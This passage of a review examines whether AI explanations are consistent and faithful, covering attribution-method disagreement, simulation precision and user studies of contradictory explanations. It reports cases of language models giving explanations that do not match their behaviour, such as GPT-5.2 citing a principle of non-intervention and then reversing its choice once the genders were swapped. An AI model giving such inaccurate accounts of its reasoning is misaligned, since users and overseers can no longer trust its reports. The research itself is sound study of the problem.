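| Gradient × input | How much do this apartment's bathrooms and area add in total? | $350,000 | $540,000 |
| Shapley | How much do they add compared with an average apartment? | $0 | −$200,000 |

The gradient method ranks bathrooms first, while gradient × input and the Shapley method rank area first. The last two also differ on whether the area raised or lowered the price. Yet all three sets of scores are correct, and the model has only two features.

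*Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends checking that two methods explain the same output and make the same comparison before treating their disagreement as a fault. If one method ranks features differently across runs with identical settings, the method is unstable. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement between methods to choices about how they remove features from the input and how they handle features that have an effect in combination.

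These differences are still a problem for someone who has to decide which explanation to act on. Of the 25 data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. In a separate online study, 25 researchers and engineers each compared five pairs of explanations of a prediction about a defendant. When they saw a disagreement, they could choose one of the explanations or say that it depended. They chose KernelSHAP, a Shapley method, in about 67% of the disagreements that involved it, but gradient × input in only 7%.

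Participants often chose a method for reasons unrelated to the case. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recently it was published, and 23% concerned a belief that LIME and Shapley methods are better for tabular data. In another 32%, participants said that one explanation matched their intuition, which is a judgement of plausibility, not faithfulness.

Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of responses showed either an arbitrary rule of thumb or no idea how to resolve disagreements. This figure comes from the 14 participants who had met disagreements in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no method, and two proposed measuring faithfulness. Fourteen people are too few to estimate what practitioners in general do, but their responses show that some professionals have no good way to resolve disagreements.

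### Accurate models with different explanations

Two models can make the same prediction for different reasons. *Can we Agree?* (2023) calls this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four people give different accounts of a crime.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana B, 2026) compared Shapley explanations from pairs of models that made identical predictions. Across 24 datasets and 93,510 comparisons, 35.4% of the pairs had a rank correlation below 0.5. Explanations mostly agreed when the models were of the same type, but often didn't when the types differed. In one example, two models judged the same defendant to be high-risk, but the main factor was prior convictions for the model built from decision trees and age for the linear model.

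Explanations can differ because the models work differently. Suppose experience raises people's pay more if they are well educated. A model built from decision trees can learn this combined effect, but a linear model can only add one amount for education and another for experience. The two models may still predict the same pay for many people, and different explanations of those predictions may both be faithful to their models.

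The explanation the defendant gets therefore depends on which model the court happens to use. But someone who uses only one of the models never sees the other's explanations, so this kind of inconsistency cannot interfere with their predictions the way the penguin answer does.

### When the model's reasoning changes

Researchers often test an explanation method by changing a few words of an input without changing its meaning or the model's prediction. If the explanation changes a lot, they conclude that the method is unreliable. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) argues that the model may have reached the same prediction in different ways. If so, a faithful explanation should change too, and a method that gave the same explanation both times would be wrong at least once.

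People tend to reason the same way about two sentences with the same meaning, but neural networks are much more sensitive to wording. Even if a model makes the same prediction for both sentences, it may have reasoned differently, because two random answers to a yes-or-no question match half of the time. Inspecting the explanations doesn't settle this either, because people who see an unexpected explanation can't tell whether the model or the explanation method is at fault (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025, *Unifying VXAI*).

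To test their objection, Ju and colleagues needed to know what information a model used without relying on an explanation method, so they trained a two-part model to classify film reviews. The first part selected about 20% of the words in a review, and the second part gave a verdict based only on those words. A program then replaced some words in each review with synonyms, searching for the version that changed the selection most while keeping the verdict the same.

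When the program could replace 10% of the words in a review, it found a version that shared no selected words with the original for 31.8% of the reviews. When it could replace 20%, this rose to 50.5%. The researchers counted synonyms as the same word, so the replacements themselves did not cause the lack of overlap.

This shows that a model can reach the same verdict from different evidence after a small change in wording. It doesn't show how often this happens, because the program searched for the worst case. The model's design may also exaggerate the effect. In a review of 15 words, the second part would receive only about three, so a slight change in how the first part ranks words could replace all of them. An ordinary model can instead give every word slightly more or less weight.

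The objection affects how to interpret other measures of consistency. In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated the average cosine similarity between Shapley explanations of film reviews with the same label. For the model BERT, the average was 0.110 on the test reviews and fell to 0.095 when they replaced some words with synonyms. They treat low scores as a sign of inconsistent reasoning, but one positive review may praise the acting and another the music, so faithful explanations of the two should differ. The score also compares the reworded reviews with each other, not with their original versions.

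The same difficulty arises when language models report on themselves. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), four models rated how unpleasant they found an impossible task. After they used a tool described as providing relief, their ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points on a seven-point scale, although the task was still impossible. The researchers take this as evidence that the reports are unfaithful. But the description may have changed the models' internal processing as well as their reports, so the lower ratings alone don't show that the reports are unfaithful.

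The best reply to Ju and colleagues is that researchers can often rule out a change in the model's reasoning, or at least make it unlikely. If they run an explanation method twice on the same input and a fixed classifier, the classifier performs the same computation both times, so any difference between the explanations must come from the method. This doesn't work for a language model that chooses its words partly at random, because when its chain of thought changes, it may have reached its answer in a different way.

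Nauta and colleagues expect slightly different inputs to have similar explanations only when the model's responses to them are nearly identical. An unchanged verdict is not enough, because the model's probability for "positive" could fall from 95% to 55%, a large change in its response, without changing the verdict. Ju and colleagues suggest testing explanation methods on models that resist small changes in wording, and leaving out low-confidence predictions.

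Changing the model while keeping the explanation method the same can also help show where inconsistency comes from. In *How Good is your Explanation?*, Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020) trained groups of five image classifiers, each on a different four-fifths of the same data, and compared their heatmaps for the same image. One of their scores, ReCo, runs from 0 to 1. It is high when heatmaps are similar for two classifiers that are both right, but different when one is right and the other is wrong.

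SmoothGrad, a gradient method, had a ReCo consistency score of 0.15 on ordinary networks and 0.90 on networks whose output could change only gradually as the image changed. The two kinds of network were about equally accurate, so the ordinary networks seem to have caused much of the inconsistency. Six of the seven methods scored higher on the second kind of network, while Grad-CAM++ scored lower.

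Fel and colleagues also damaged some classifiers by adding noise to their weights or training them on wrong labels. ReCo fell, but a standard faithfulness score hardly changed. The heatmaps apparently still reflected what the classifiers were doing, though the classifiers had become less consistent with each other.

*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) suggests that the explanation method matters too. It compares heatmaps from chest X-ray classifiers before and after further training, using 2,430 images that the classifiers got right both times. It measures stability as the area highlighted both times divided by the area highlighted at least once. With one heatmap method, the classifier InceptionV3 scored 0.78 and DenseNet201 scored 0.70. With another, InceptionV3 scored 0.64 and DenseNet201 scored 0.69, so DenseNet201 now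 seemed more stable. A third classifier came last with both methods.

It may not matter much to someone trying to predict a model whether the inconsistency comes from the model or the explanation method. If a bank's model uses different reasoning for two nearly identical applicants, even a faithful explanation of the first decision is a poor guide to the second.

### Consistency, faithfulness and truth

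*On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) treats strong disagreement between methods as a warning not to trust one explanation without further checks. It also notes that methods can agree and all be wrong, so agreement does not prove that their explanations are faithful.

Consistency doesn't guarantee truth. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) presents ways to make a model's answers more consistent with one another, but they don't ensure that the answers are true. If a model explained that all birds can fly and then answered that penguins can fly, it would be consistent, and its explanation might be faithful, but its answer would be wrong.

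The next table shows how consistency and faithfulness can combine. In each case, a model has classified two similar pictures as wolves. The explanations are consistent if they give the same reason for both.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Consistent** | The model relies on the snow in both pictures, and both explanations give snow as the reason. | The model relies on the snow in both pictures, but both explanations give the shape of the ears as the reason. |
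| **Inconsistent** | The model relies on the snow in one picture and the ears in the other, and each explanation gives the correct reason. | The model relies on the snow in both pictures, but one explanation gives the ears as the reason and the other gives the fur. |

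## Why might inconsistent explanations mislead people about a model?

The argument that inconsistent explanations mislead people has four steps:

1. People use the explanation of one answer to predict a model's answers to other questions.
2. Their predictions are right only if the model behaves as the explanation implies.
3. A model that gives inconsistent explanations does not always behave as they imply.
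4. People who read its explanations therefore form a wrong mental model.

The reader of the sparrow answer follows these steps. How often this happens in practice depends on how people use explanations and how models behave.

### Do people apply an explanation to new cases?

Some people apply a model's explanation of one answer to other questions. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, for example, one participant applied what an explanation said about free school lunches to the next question.

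Chen, Zhong and colleagues, who developed a measure of how often explanations lead to wrong predictions, assumed that people use a model's explanation to predict its other answers. They told crowdworkers to predict the model's answer to a new question by following the explanation wherever it was relevant and using their own knowledge only to fill gaps. If the explanation was that omnivores can use chopsticks, they had to predict that the model would say pigs can use chopsticks, because pigs are omnivores. Someone who read this explanation outside an experiment might just think the model had made a silly mistake, and not know whether it would make the same mistake again.

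Even with instructions, crowdworkers drew different conclusions from the same explanation. One explanation compared the lifespans of monkeys and humans to decide which lives longer. Some crowdworkers thought they could infer the model's answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?", because it would compare lifespans again. Others thought they couldn't, because the explanation didn't mention turtles or sharks. Agreement between crowdworkers was 0.50 on yes-or-no questions and 0.27 on a second task, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. So two people can read the same explanation and expect different answers from a model, whose actual answers can then match one person's expectations and contradict the other's.

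### Wrong predictions without inconsistency

A reader's prediction can also fail when the model has not contradicted itself. If the model has wrongly learned that pigs are not omnivores, it can answer that pigs can't use chopsticks without contradicting its explanation, but the reader's prediction is still wrong.

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) criticise one of Chen, Zhong and colleagues' examples because the explanation leaves out information a reader needs to predict the model's answer to a follow-up question. The explanation was that a hummingbird weighs 2 grams and a pea 1 gram, so the two would not balance on a scale. The follow-up question was whether a pea would balance a dollar bill, but the explanation doesn't include the weight the model would use for a dollar bill.

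People may also apply an explanation too widely. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) describes a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. For a review with the words "not bad", LIME showed that "not" counted towards a positive verdict. A reader might expect "not" to count the same way in the next review, but in a review with the words "not good" it counted towards a negative one. The two explanations look inconsistent, even though the model handled both phrases sensibly. The reader needed to know when the first explanation applied.

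Ribeiro and colleagues' solution was to explain a verdict with a rule that states when it applies. For example, if a review contains both "not" and "bad", the model will call it positive at least 95% of the time. They report that people who saw such rules predicted the model's verdicts more precisely, and with less effort, than people who saw LIME's weights or no explanation. Hase and Bansal later found no significant benefit from the same kind of rule. This may be because Ribeiro and colleagues' measure of precision counted only the cases where people felt confident enough to predict, while Hase and Bansal measured accuracy on every case. A rule with clear conditions may mostly help people recognise when they don't know what the model will do.

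The argument's third step is true by definition when an explanation conflicts with the model's answer to a related question, but it isn't necessarily true for other kinds of inconsistency. For example, a language model might attribute a loan refusal to low income on one run and to a short credit history on the next. Readers of either explanation will expect the model to refuse similar applicants, and both groups may be right.

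### Simulation precision and generality

Chen, Zhong and colleagues measure how often a model's answers match what its explanation implies. For each explanation, they collect a set of follow-up questions and remove those that the explanation doesn't settle. They call the remaining set *C\**. The first measure, simulation precision, is the share of these questions on which the expected answer matches the model's actual answer:

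precision = (1 ÷ |*C\**|) × Σ **1**[*h*(*x′*) = *o*(*x′*)]

Here |*C\**| is the number of questions in the set, *h*(*x′*) is the answer a person expects for question *x′*, and *o*(*x′*) is the answer the model gives. The bracket equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't.

The second measure, simulation generality, is higher when the explanation settles a more varied set of questions:

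generality = 1 − average of α(*x′*, *x″*) over all pairs of different questions in *C\**

The function α scores how similar two questions are, usually from 0 to 1.

As an invented example, suppose a model has answered that sparrows can fly because all birds can fly, and then answers ten follow-up questions:

| Follow-up question | Answer expected from the explanation | Model's answer | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
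| Can eagles fly? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can robins fly? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can owls fly? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can ducks fly? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can parrots fly? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can penguins fly? | Yes | No | No |
| Can ostriches fly? | Yes | No | No |
| Can bats fly? | Not settled | Yes | – |
| Can salmon swim? | Not settled | Yes | – |
| Do sparrows lay eggs? | Not settled | Yes | – |

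The explanation settles seven of the questions, and five of those answers match, so precision is 5 ÷ 7, or 71%. The three unsettled questions don't affect the precision.

One way to score the similarity of two questions is to divide the number of words they share by the number of distinct words across the two, ignoring common words such as "can". "Can eagles fly?" and "Can owls fly?" share one word out of three (eagles, owls, fly), so their similarity is ⅓. All 21 pairs of the seven questions have the same similarity, so generality is 1 − ⅓, or 0.67, which seems high for questions that all ask whether birds can fly. Chen, Zhong and colleagues also used cosine similarity, which compares meaning. The follow-up questions in their yes-or-no experiment scored 0.66 for generality by shared words but only 0.30 by cosine similarity.

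Precision depends heavily on the choice of questions. If we replaced robins, owls and ducks with kiwis, emus and cassowaries, and the model correctly answered that these can't fly, precision would fall to 2 ÷ 7, or 29%, even though the model and its explanation hadn't changed. Chen, Zhong and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that people choose questions relevant to their own use of the model.

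Precision can also rise without any change in the model's answers. If the explanation were "All birds except penguins and ostriches can fly", all seven answers in the table would match it.

Simulation precision and generality resemble earlier measures. *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) defined coverage as how often people think they can predict a model, and precision as how accurate they are when they do. In the example, coverage would be 70%, because the explanation lets people predict the model's answers to seven of the ten questions. The paper also considered the effort an explanation requires, which the newer measures leave out.

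### Results from 2023

Chen, Zhong and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two tasks. In one, the models answered yes-or-no questions that require several facts, such as the one about finding a BLT in Casablanca. In the other, they chose the more helpful of two replies to an online post. Language models wrote the follow-up questions. Three crowdworkers who had passed an exam on the instructions judged each follow-up for the yes-or-no task, and GPT-4 judged the follow-ups for the other task.

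| Task and type of explanation | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions, chain of thought | 77.3% | 81.1% |
| Yes-or-no questions, post-hoc | 76.8% | 83.9% |
| More helpful reply, chain of thought | 86.3% | 93.0% |
| More helpful reply, post-hoc | 85.2% | 91.5% |

On the yes-or-no questions, someone who followed the explanations would therefore have been wrong about 16% to 23% of the time. The question about pork belly in Casablanca is one example.

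GPT-4's explanations were more precise than GPT-3.5's on both tasks. The researchers expected chain-of-thought explanations to be more precise than post-hoc ones, because the model writes them before it answers, but they found no clear difference. Explanations that settled a more varied set of questions were no more or less precise than others.

To check that precision can detect bad explanations, the researchers took questions the model had answered correctly and made it justify the answer it had not chosen. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the measure can clearly detect explanations that badly contradict a model's behaviour. But the crowdworkers had instructions to follow the explanations, which made a large fall almost inevitable. An ordinary reader might notice that such an explanation was wrong and ignore it.

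The crowdworkers' plausibility ratings had almost no correlation with the explanations' precision. The researchers compared the two across four explanations for each question, and the average correlation was 0.01 or 0.02, depending on the formula. The raters' scores had a correlation of about 0.38 with one another, so disagreement between raters can't fully account for the result. The researchers conclude that training models to write explanations people approve of may not make the explanations more precise.

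The true correlation may be somewhat higher. The researchers generated ten follow-up questions for each explanation, and the explanations settled about 59% of them. Each explanation's precision so depends on about six answers, and one answer changes it by about 17 percentage points. That much random variation would weaken any measured correlation. The four explanations also came from only two models, which may not have differed enough in quality.

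### Open-ended answers

Models often write a paragraph instead of a yes or no. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, adapted the measures to news summaries and medical advice. Nobody can predict the exact words of a summary, so they checked how much of what an explanation called important turned up in later outputs:

1. GPT-4 Turbo summarised an article or answered a patient's question, and explained its output.
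2. It split the explanation into separate points, such as that a summary should include the key event.
3. It wrote three new articles or patients' questions to which the explanation should apply, then responded to them.
4. Student annotators checked which points appeared in each response.

Precision is the share of an explanation's points that appear in the new summary. If four out of five points appear, precision is 80%.

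| Task and type of explanation | Generality | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries, chain of thought | 0.52 | 81% |
| News summaries, post-hoc | 0.49 | 89% |
| Medical advice, chain of thought | 0.20 | 51% |
| Medical advice, post-hoc | 0.26 | 59% |

A larger test with GPT-4 Turbo in place of the annotators gave a similar pattern. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, precision was 66–93% for summaries and 46–66% for medical advice.

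Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models can explain a skill, such as summarising, better than they can explain answers that depend on a lot of knowledge. But low precision on medical questions isn't always a fault. In one of their examples, a model might recommend less intense exercise to someone who has chest pain while exercising. If the person adds that they recently started taking a high-caffeine supplement, the advice should change even though the symptom is the same, and the model might recommend stopping the supplement.

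Errors in the procedure may also have lowered the medical scores. Annotators found that GPT-4 Turbo had split 96% of the summary explanations correctly but only 57% of the medical ones. Of the new articles, 74 of 76 contained everything the explanation called important, compared with 52 of the 90 new medical questions, and the researchers excluded the rest. Precision reached 100% when the model could see its original explanation while writing the new response. This shows that the procedure can detect full agreement, but it doesn't rule out errors in the ordinary scores.

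The researchers conclude that explanations help users predict summaries, but their annotators only checked whether points from an explanation appeared in a finished text. The summary explanations were very general because the researchers had told the model to avoid specific topics. Most people already expect a news summary to include the key event, so an explanation that mentions it can be precise without giving them new information.

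### A claim that is partly true by definition

Chen, Singh and colleagues later trained a model to give more consistent explanations. They note that "consistency" is their term for what was called simulation precision in the 2023 experiment.

Part of the claim about inconsistency is true by this definition. An inconsistent explanation is one from which a user would draw wrong expectations, so someone who relies on it will have wrong expectations, and no experiment could show otherwise.

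Inconsistent explanations may not harm real readers, who might not apply an explanation to a new case, might know enough to doubt it, or might correct their mental model when they see the next answer. Chen, Zhong and colleagues evaluated each explanation on its own, but acknowledge that people usually interact with a system over several rounds and can ask follow-up questions. Someone who wrongly predicted that the model would say penguins can fly may predict its answer about ostriches better after seeing what it says about penguins.

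### Precise compared with what?

Because simulation precision has no baseline, the model with the more precise explanations may even be the one whose explanations help people less. Suppose two models' explanations settle every question in a test, and people always follow them:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions without explanations | 92% | 60% |
| Correct predictions with explanations (precision) | 90% | 75% |
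| Uplift | −2 points | +15 points |

Model A's explanations are more consistent with its behaviour, but they make people slightly worse at predicting that behaviour. Model B's explanations are often wrong, but they still help people a lot because people know so little about the model.

Precision can also look high because it excludes questions that an explanation doesn't settle, which were about 41% of the questions in Chen, Zhong and colleagues' yes-or-no experiment. If people had guessed those answers at random and got 82% of the others right, their overall accuracy would have been about 69%. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* also tested GPT-4 on questions from the same dataset, but required participants to predict every answer. They got about 63% right with explanations, only about 2 percentage points more than without them.

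Mayne and colleagues added a baseline to the test and applied it to 18 newer models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Each model made judgments from short profiles, such as whether a patient had heart disease or whether an employee was likely to leave. Five other language models then predicted what that model would decide if one or two details in a profile were changed. They did this both with and without the model's explanation of its original judgment.

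Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy for all 18 models, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. Because a predictor that is already right 90% of the time has little room to improve, Mayne and colleagues also calculate how much of the possible improvement the explanations achieve:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 84%, they add 4 of the 20 possible points, a normalised gain of 20%. The normalised gain ranged from 11% to 37% across the 18 models.

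The models' explanations were sometimes inconsistent with their behaviour. Among the ten models with reported figures, 6% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that because the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

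This is the strongest evidence that explanations can be useful overall even if they are sometimes inconsistent. But it comes from language models rather than people, and people may gain less. The profiles also suit explanations unusually well, since each lists the same few facts and the new case differs in only one or two.

Mayne and colleagues also estimated how much a model's random variation limits prediction. If a model answers the same question "yes" on 80% of runs and "no" on the rest, nobody can predict a single answer with more than 80% accuracy, however good the explanation. They ran two models many times on each question and calculated the score from always predicting the more likely answer. For Qwen3-32B, this highest possible normalised gain was 78%, and the explanations achieved 36%. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91% and 35%. Random variation therefore accounts for some,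 but less than half, of the gap between the explanations' scores and 100%.

When the researchers replaced a model's explanation with one that a different model had written for the same verdict, the predictors did almost as well. The normalised gain fell from 36% to 32% for the GPT-5 models and from 35% to 33% for the Gemma 3 models. So most of the benefit seems to come from a sensible argument for the verdict, and only a small part from information about the model itself.

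### Regular errors are easier to learn

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), which both groups of Chen and colleagues cite, comes closer to testing whether inconsistent behaviour is hard to understand. The experiment examined how people learn which cases an AI system gets wrong. Participants played a game in which objects moved along an assembly line and an AI system called Marvin judged whether each one was defective.

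Participants could accept Marvin's judgement or press a button that worked out the right answer. They earned 4 cents for accepting a correct judgement, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing for pressing the button. Accepting therefore made money on average only if Marvin was right more than 80% of the time. Participants could not judge the objects themselves, so to earn money they had to learn which kinds of object Marvin got wrong. After each round, they found out whether they had chosen well.

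In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One participant first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. After several more mistakes, the participant worked out that colour didn't matter and made the right choice every time from then on.

The researchers varied Marvin's errors in several ways:

- **Simplicity.** Participants earned more when one description, such as "red squares", covered all of Marvin's errors than when it took two, such as "red squares and small circles".
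- **Number of features.** Participants generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible patterns to consider.
- **Regularity.** When Marvin made errors only on objects that fitted the pattern, participants improved with practice, even if it got some of those objects right. When it was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern and 15% of the rest, they hardly improved, and only about half chose the best action.

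The last result suggests that people struggle to form a mental model of a system with scattered errors. But participants also had less reason to learn in that version. Someone who knew the pattern perfectly and accepted Marvin's judgement on all the other objects would have earned an average of only 1 cent each time (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), compared with 4 cents when the errors were regular. Each group had only 25 people, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove careless participants. This may also have removed people who tried but could not find the pattern.

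Marvin gave no explanations, so the experiment doesn't show that inconsistent explanations do harm. It does suggest that the pattern of a model's exceptions matters. If a model explains that all birds can fly but always answers correctly about flightless birds, it contradicts its explanation in a regular way that a person could soon learn. The model would be much harder to predict if it made an exception for penguins on some days and for eagles on others.

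Behaviour that looks erratic can also have a regular cause. *Would this change your answer?* describes code that produces random numbers within a range. When the code's two settings were named "max" and "min", the model Gemma 3 27B described the range wrongly in 26 of 30 attempts, compared with only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". Someone who saw both results without knowing about the names would probably think the model made mistakes at random. An explanation that mentioned the names would let them predict the error.

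Later work has not settled how much this kind of regularity matters. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, 577 people used an AI that generated diagrams and made errors 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. They used it less when they saw more errors, but errors on easy tasks did not reduce their use significantly more than errors on hard ones. The researchers leave it to future work to vary how easily people can learn the pattern of errors.

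### What the cited experiments varied

The papers that developed simulation precision cite other studies to show that explanations and mental models matter. A direct test of the claim about inconsistency would give some people consistent explanations and others inconsistent ones, then compare how well they understood the model. None of these five experiments did that:

| Experiment | What researchers varied | Was it the consistency of explanations? |
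|---|---|---|
| Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2018) | Whether people saw which parts of a picture had influenced a model | No |
| Ribeiro and colleagues (2018) | Whether people saw rules, word weights or no explanation | No |
| Lage and colleagues (2019) | The length of rules, repeated conditions and new concepts | No |
| Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) | How simple and regular a system's errors were | No, there were no explanations |
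| Hase and Bansal (2020) | The explanation method, and whether people had seen explanations yet | No |

Hase and Bansal's experiment measured how accurately people predicted the outputs of two models, although Chen, Singh and colleagues cite it as a measurement of consistency. Some of the explanations in the experiment may well have been inconsistent with the models' later outputs, but Hase and Bansal did not compare the explanations on that basis.

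Judging by their titles, the other studies of people that these papers cite are about different subjects. Mac Aodha and colleagues (2018) and Goyal and colleagues (2019) wrote about visual explanations, and Chen, Zhong and colleagues cite them for the idea that people can learn difficult tasks from AI models. Norkute and colleagues (2021) assessed explanations of legal summaries, Joshi and colleagues (2023) asked whether the reasons models write are useful to people, and Cassidy (2009) studied how people's perceptions affect their use of automation. Limpijankit and colleagues also cite Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) on the costs and benefits of using explanations, and Senoner and colleagues (2024) on whether explanations improve performance at work with AI.

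## How do people react when explanations contradict each other?

When people see an AI contradict itself, they usually trust it less and are less willing to follow it. This helps them when the AI is wrong, but it can also lead them to reject correct answers. Most of the evidence is about whether people accept an answer, not whether they can predict what a model will do next.

### Contradictions within one answer

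Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, came closest to testing how people react to contradictory explanations from a language model. They first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer three questions each. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of the 48 cases, and in nine of these the participant ended up agreeing with it.

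Some participants became suspicious when ChatGPT contradicted itself. In one response, it claimed that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo, but also that each city had hosted them twice. In another case, a participant wanted to know whether Tesla's first car or the company Dropbox came first. ChatGPT dated the car to 2008 and later to 2006. The participant noticed the change, checked individual facts in three more rounds of questions, and reached the correct answer. Some participants became more confident when ChatGPT gave the same answer several times.

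Kim and colleagues then ran a preregistered experiment with 308 US adults. Each person answered eight hard factual questions with help from "Theta", an invented AI whose answers the researchers had prepared using real language models. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Half came with an explanation, and half with links to sources.

| What came with Theta's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
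|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Without explanations, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, probably because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.

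Of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, three contained a contradiction:

- Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.
- It answered that skin has a higher percentage of water than lungs, but gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs.
- It answered that all mammals except the platypus give birth to live young, but mentioned that echidnas don't.

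The next table covers only wrong answers, with and without sources. The figures for no explanation are averages of the two relevant rows above.

| Explanation of the wrong answer | Number of judgements | Theta's answer accepted | Participant's answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 616 | 73.2% | 26.8% |
| Consistent | 461 | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Contradictory | 155 | 69.7% | 30.3% |

People accepted significantly fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent. Nineteen participants wrote that they had disagreed with Theta when its responses were contradictory. But the contradictions mostly just cancelled the explanation's persuasive effect. Kim and colleagues also say overreliance was lower with contradictory explanations than with none, but that difference is only 3.5 percentage points and could easily be due to chance.

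The researchers used contradictions that happened to occur in three explanations rather than assigning them at random, so people may have rejected those answers more often because the questions were easier or the wrong answers less tempting. No right answer came with a contradictory explanation, so the experiment also can't show whether contradictions make people reject right answers.

The three contradictions were also unusually helpful, because each explanation contained the facts needed to correct the answer. Anyone who compared 213 million with 430 million could work out that Brazil has about half the continent's people. A contradiction between two false statements would show that something was wrong but wouldn't give the reader the right answer.

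### Conflicting answers to the same question

A language model can also give different answers when someone asks it the same question again. In an experiment on this, 252 people read one, two or three passages from an AI assistant called Infomigo about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom and others named Germany. The researchers edited the passages so that both versions made similar points, such as the importance of the country's universities.

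People rated the AI's ability lower when the passages conflicted, whether they read two or three. One participant wrote that you couldn't trust the AI to give "a real answer". Others still thought well of it because the reasoning in each passage seemed sound.

Conflicting passages also made people less willing to change their minds. Participants had answered the question before reading anything. The table shows how many switched to the AI's answer, counting only those whose first answer differed from the one in all or most of their passages.

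| Passages | Switched when the AI's answer was right | Switched when the AI's answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One passage, or several that agreed | 36 of 38 (95%) | 18 of 19 (95%) |
| Two against one | 27 of 38 (71%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

The numbers are small, but contradictory explanations seem to have made people less likely to switch to the AI's answer, by about the same amount whether that answer was right or wrong. People became more sceptical but no better at telling which answer to believe.

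The researchers also report that conflict improved people's comprehension when they read two passages, but had no significant effect when they read three. The improvement is doubtful because average comprehension scores were similar for people with conflicting and consistent passages, and the benefit appeared only after a statistical adjustment for other differences, including the share of passages that were right. Two passages conflict only when exactly one is right, so no adjustment can separate the effect of conflict from the effect of reading one right passage.

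The comprehension score also seems to have counted "Germany" as a mistake even when every passage a person read named Germany. People with two wrong passages would therefore have scored badly however carefully they read, which makes conflicting passages look helpful by comparison.

Some participants said the conflict made them read more carefully. One wrote that "having different answers to the question made me think more". Some who saw three passages counted how many supported each answer. One of them was confident in the wrong answer because two of the three passages mentioned Germany. Everyone read about the same question, so the experiment can't show whether people would react similarly to other topics or remember the conflict the next time they used the AI.

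### Opposing explanations on purpose

Some researchers deliberately give people conflicting explanations. In *Dissenting Explanations*, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) compare an explanation to a lawyer's argument for one side and propose that people should also hear the other side. They define a dissenting explanation as one from a second model that makes a different prediction.

In their experiment, 178 people judged whether 20 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Everyone saw the main model's predictions, which were right for 12 reviews and wrong for eight. There were four groups of about 45 people:

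- One group saw only the predictions.
- Another also saw highlighted words that supported each prediction.
- A third saw those words, followed by a second model's opposite prediction and the words that supported it.
- The last group saw words for and against each prediction, all from the main model.

People who saw the dissenting explanations accepted significantly fewer wrong predictions than people who saw only supporting words. They also accepted fewer than people who saw words for and against from one model, so the benefit probably didn't come just from having evidence on both sides. They reported the least trust in the AI. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

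Reingold and colleagues conclude that dissenting explanations reduce overreliance without reducing accuracy. But if accuracy stayed the same, people must also have rejected more of the right predictions. For example, if acceptance of wrong predictions fell by 15 percentage points, people would correctly judge 1.2 more of the eight reviews the AI got wrong (0.15 × 8). Their total score could stay the same only if they misjudged 1.2 more of the 12 reviews the AI got right.

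People who saw dissenting explanations seem to have gone back to judging for themselves. Another 45 people judged the reviews without any AI and were right 61% of the time. Their agreement with the main model was only slightly above chance, at 0.12 out of 1. Agreement was higher, at 0.34, among people who saw supporting explanations, but people who saw dissenting explanations agreed with the model about as little as those who had no AI.

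Ignoring the AI did no harm in this experiment because the main model was right on only 60% of the reviews, about as often as people working alone. The researchers had chosen the reviews from the 10% on which the two models disagreed. On hotel reviews in general, the main model was right about 87% of the time, so someone who learned to ignore it would lose a lot of accuracy.

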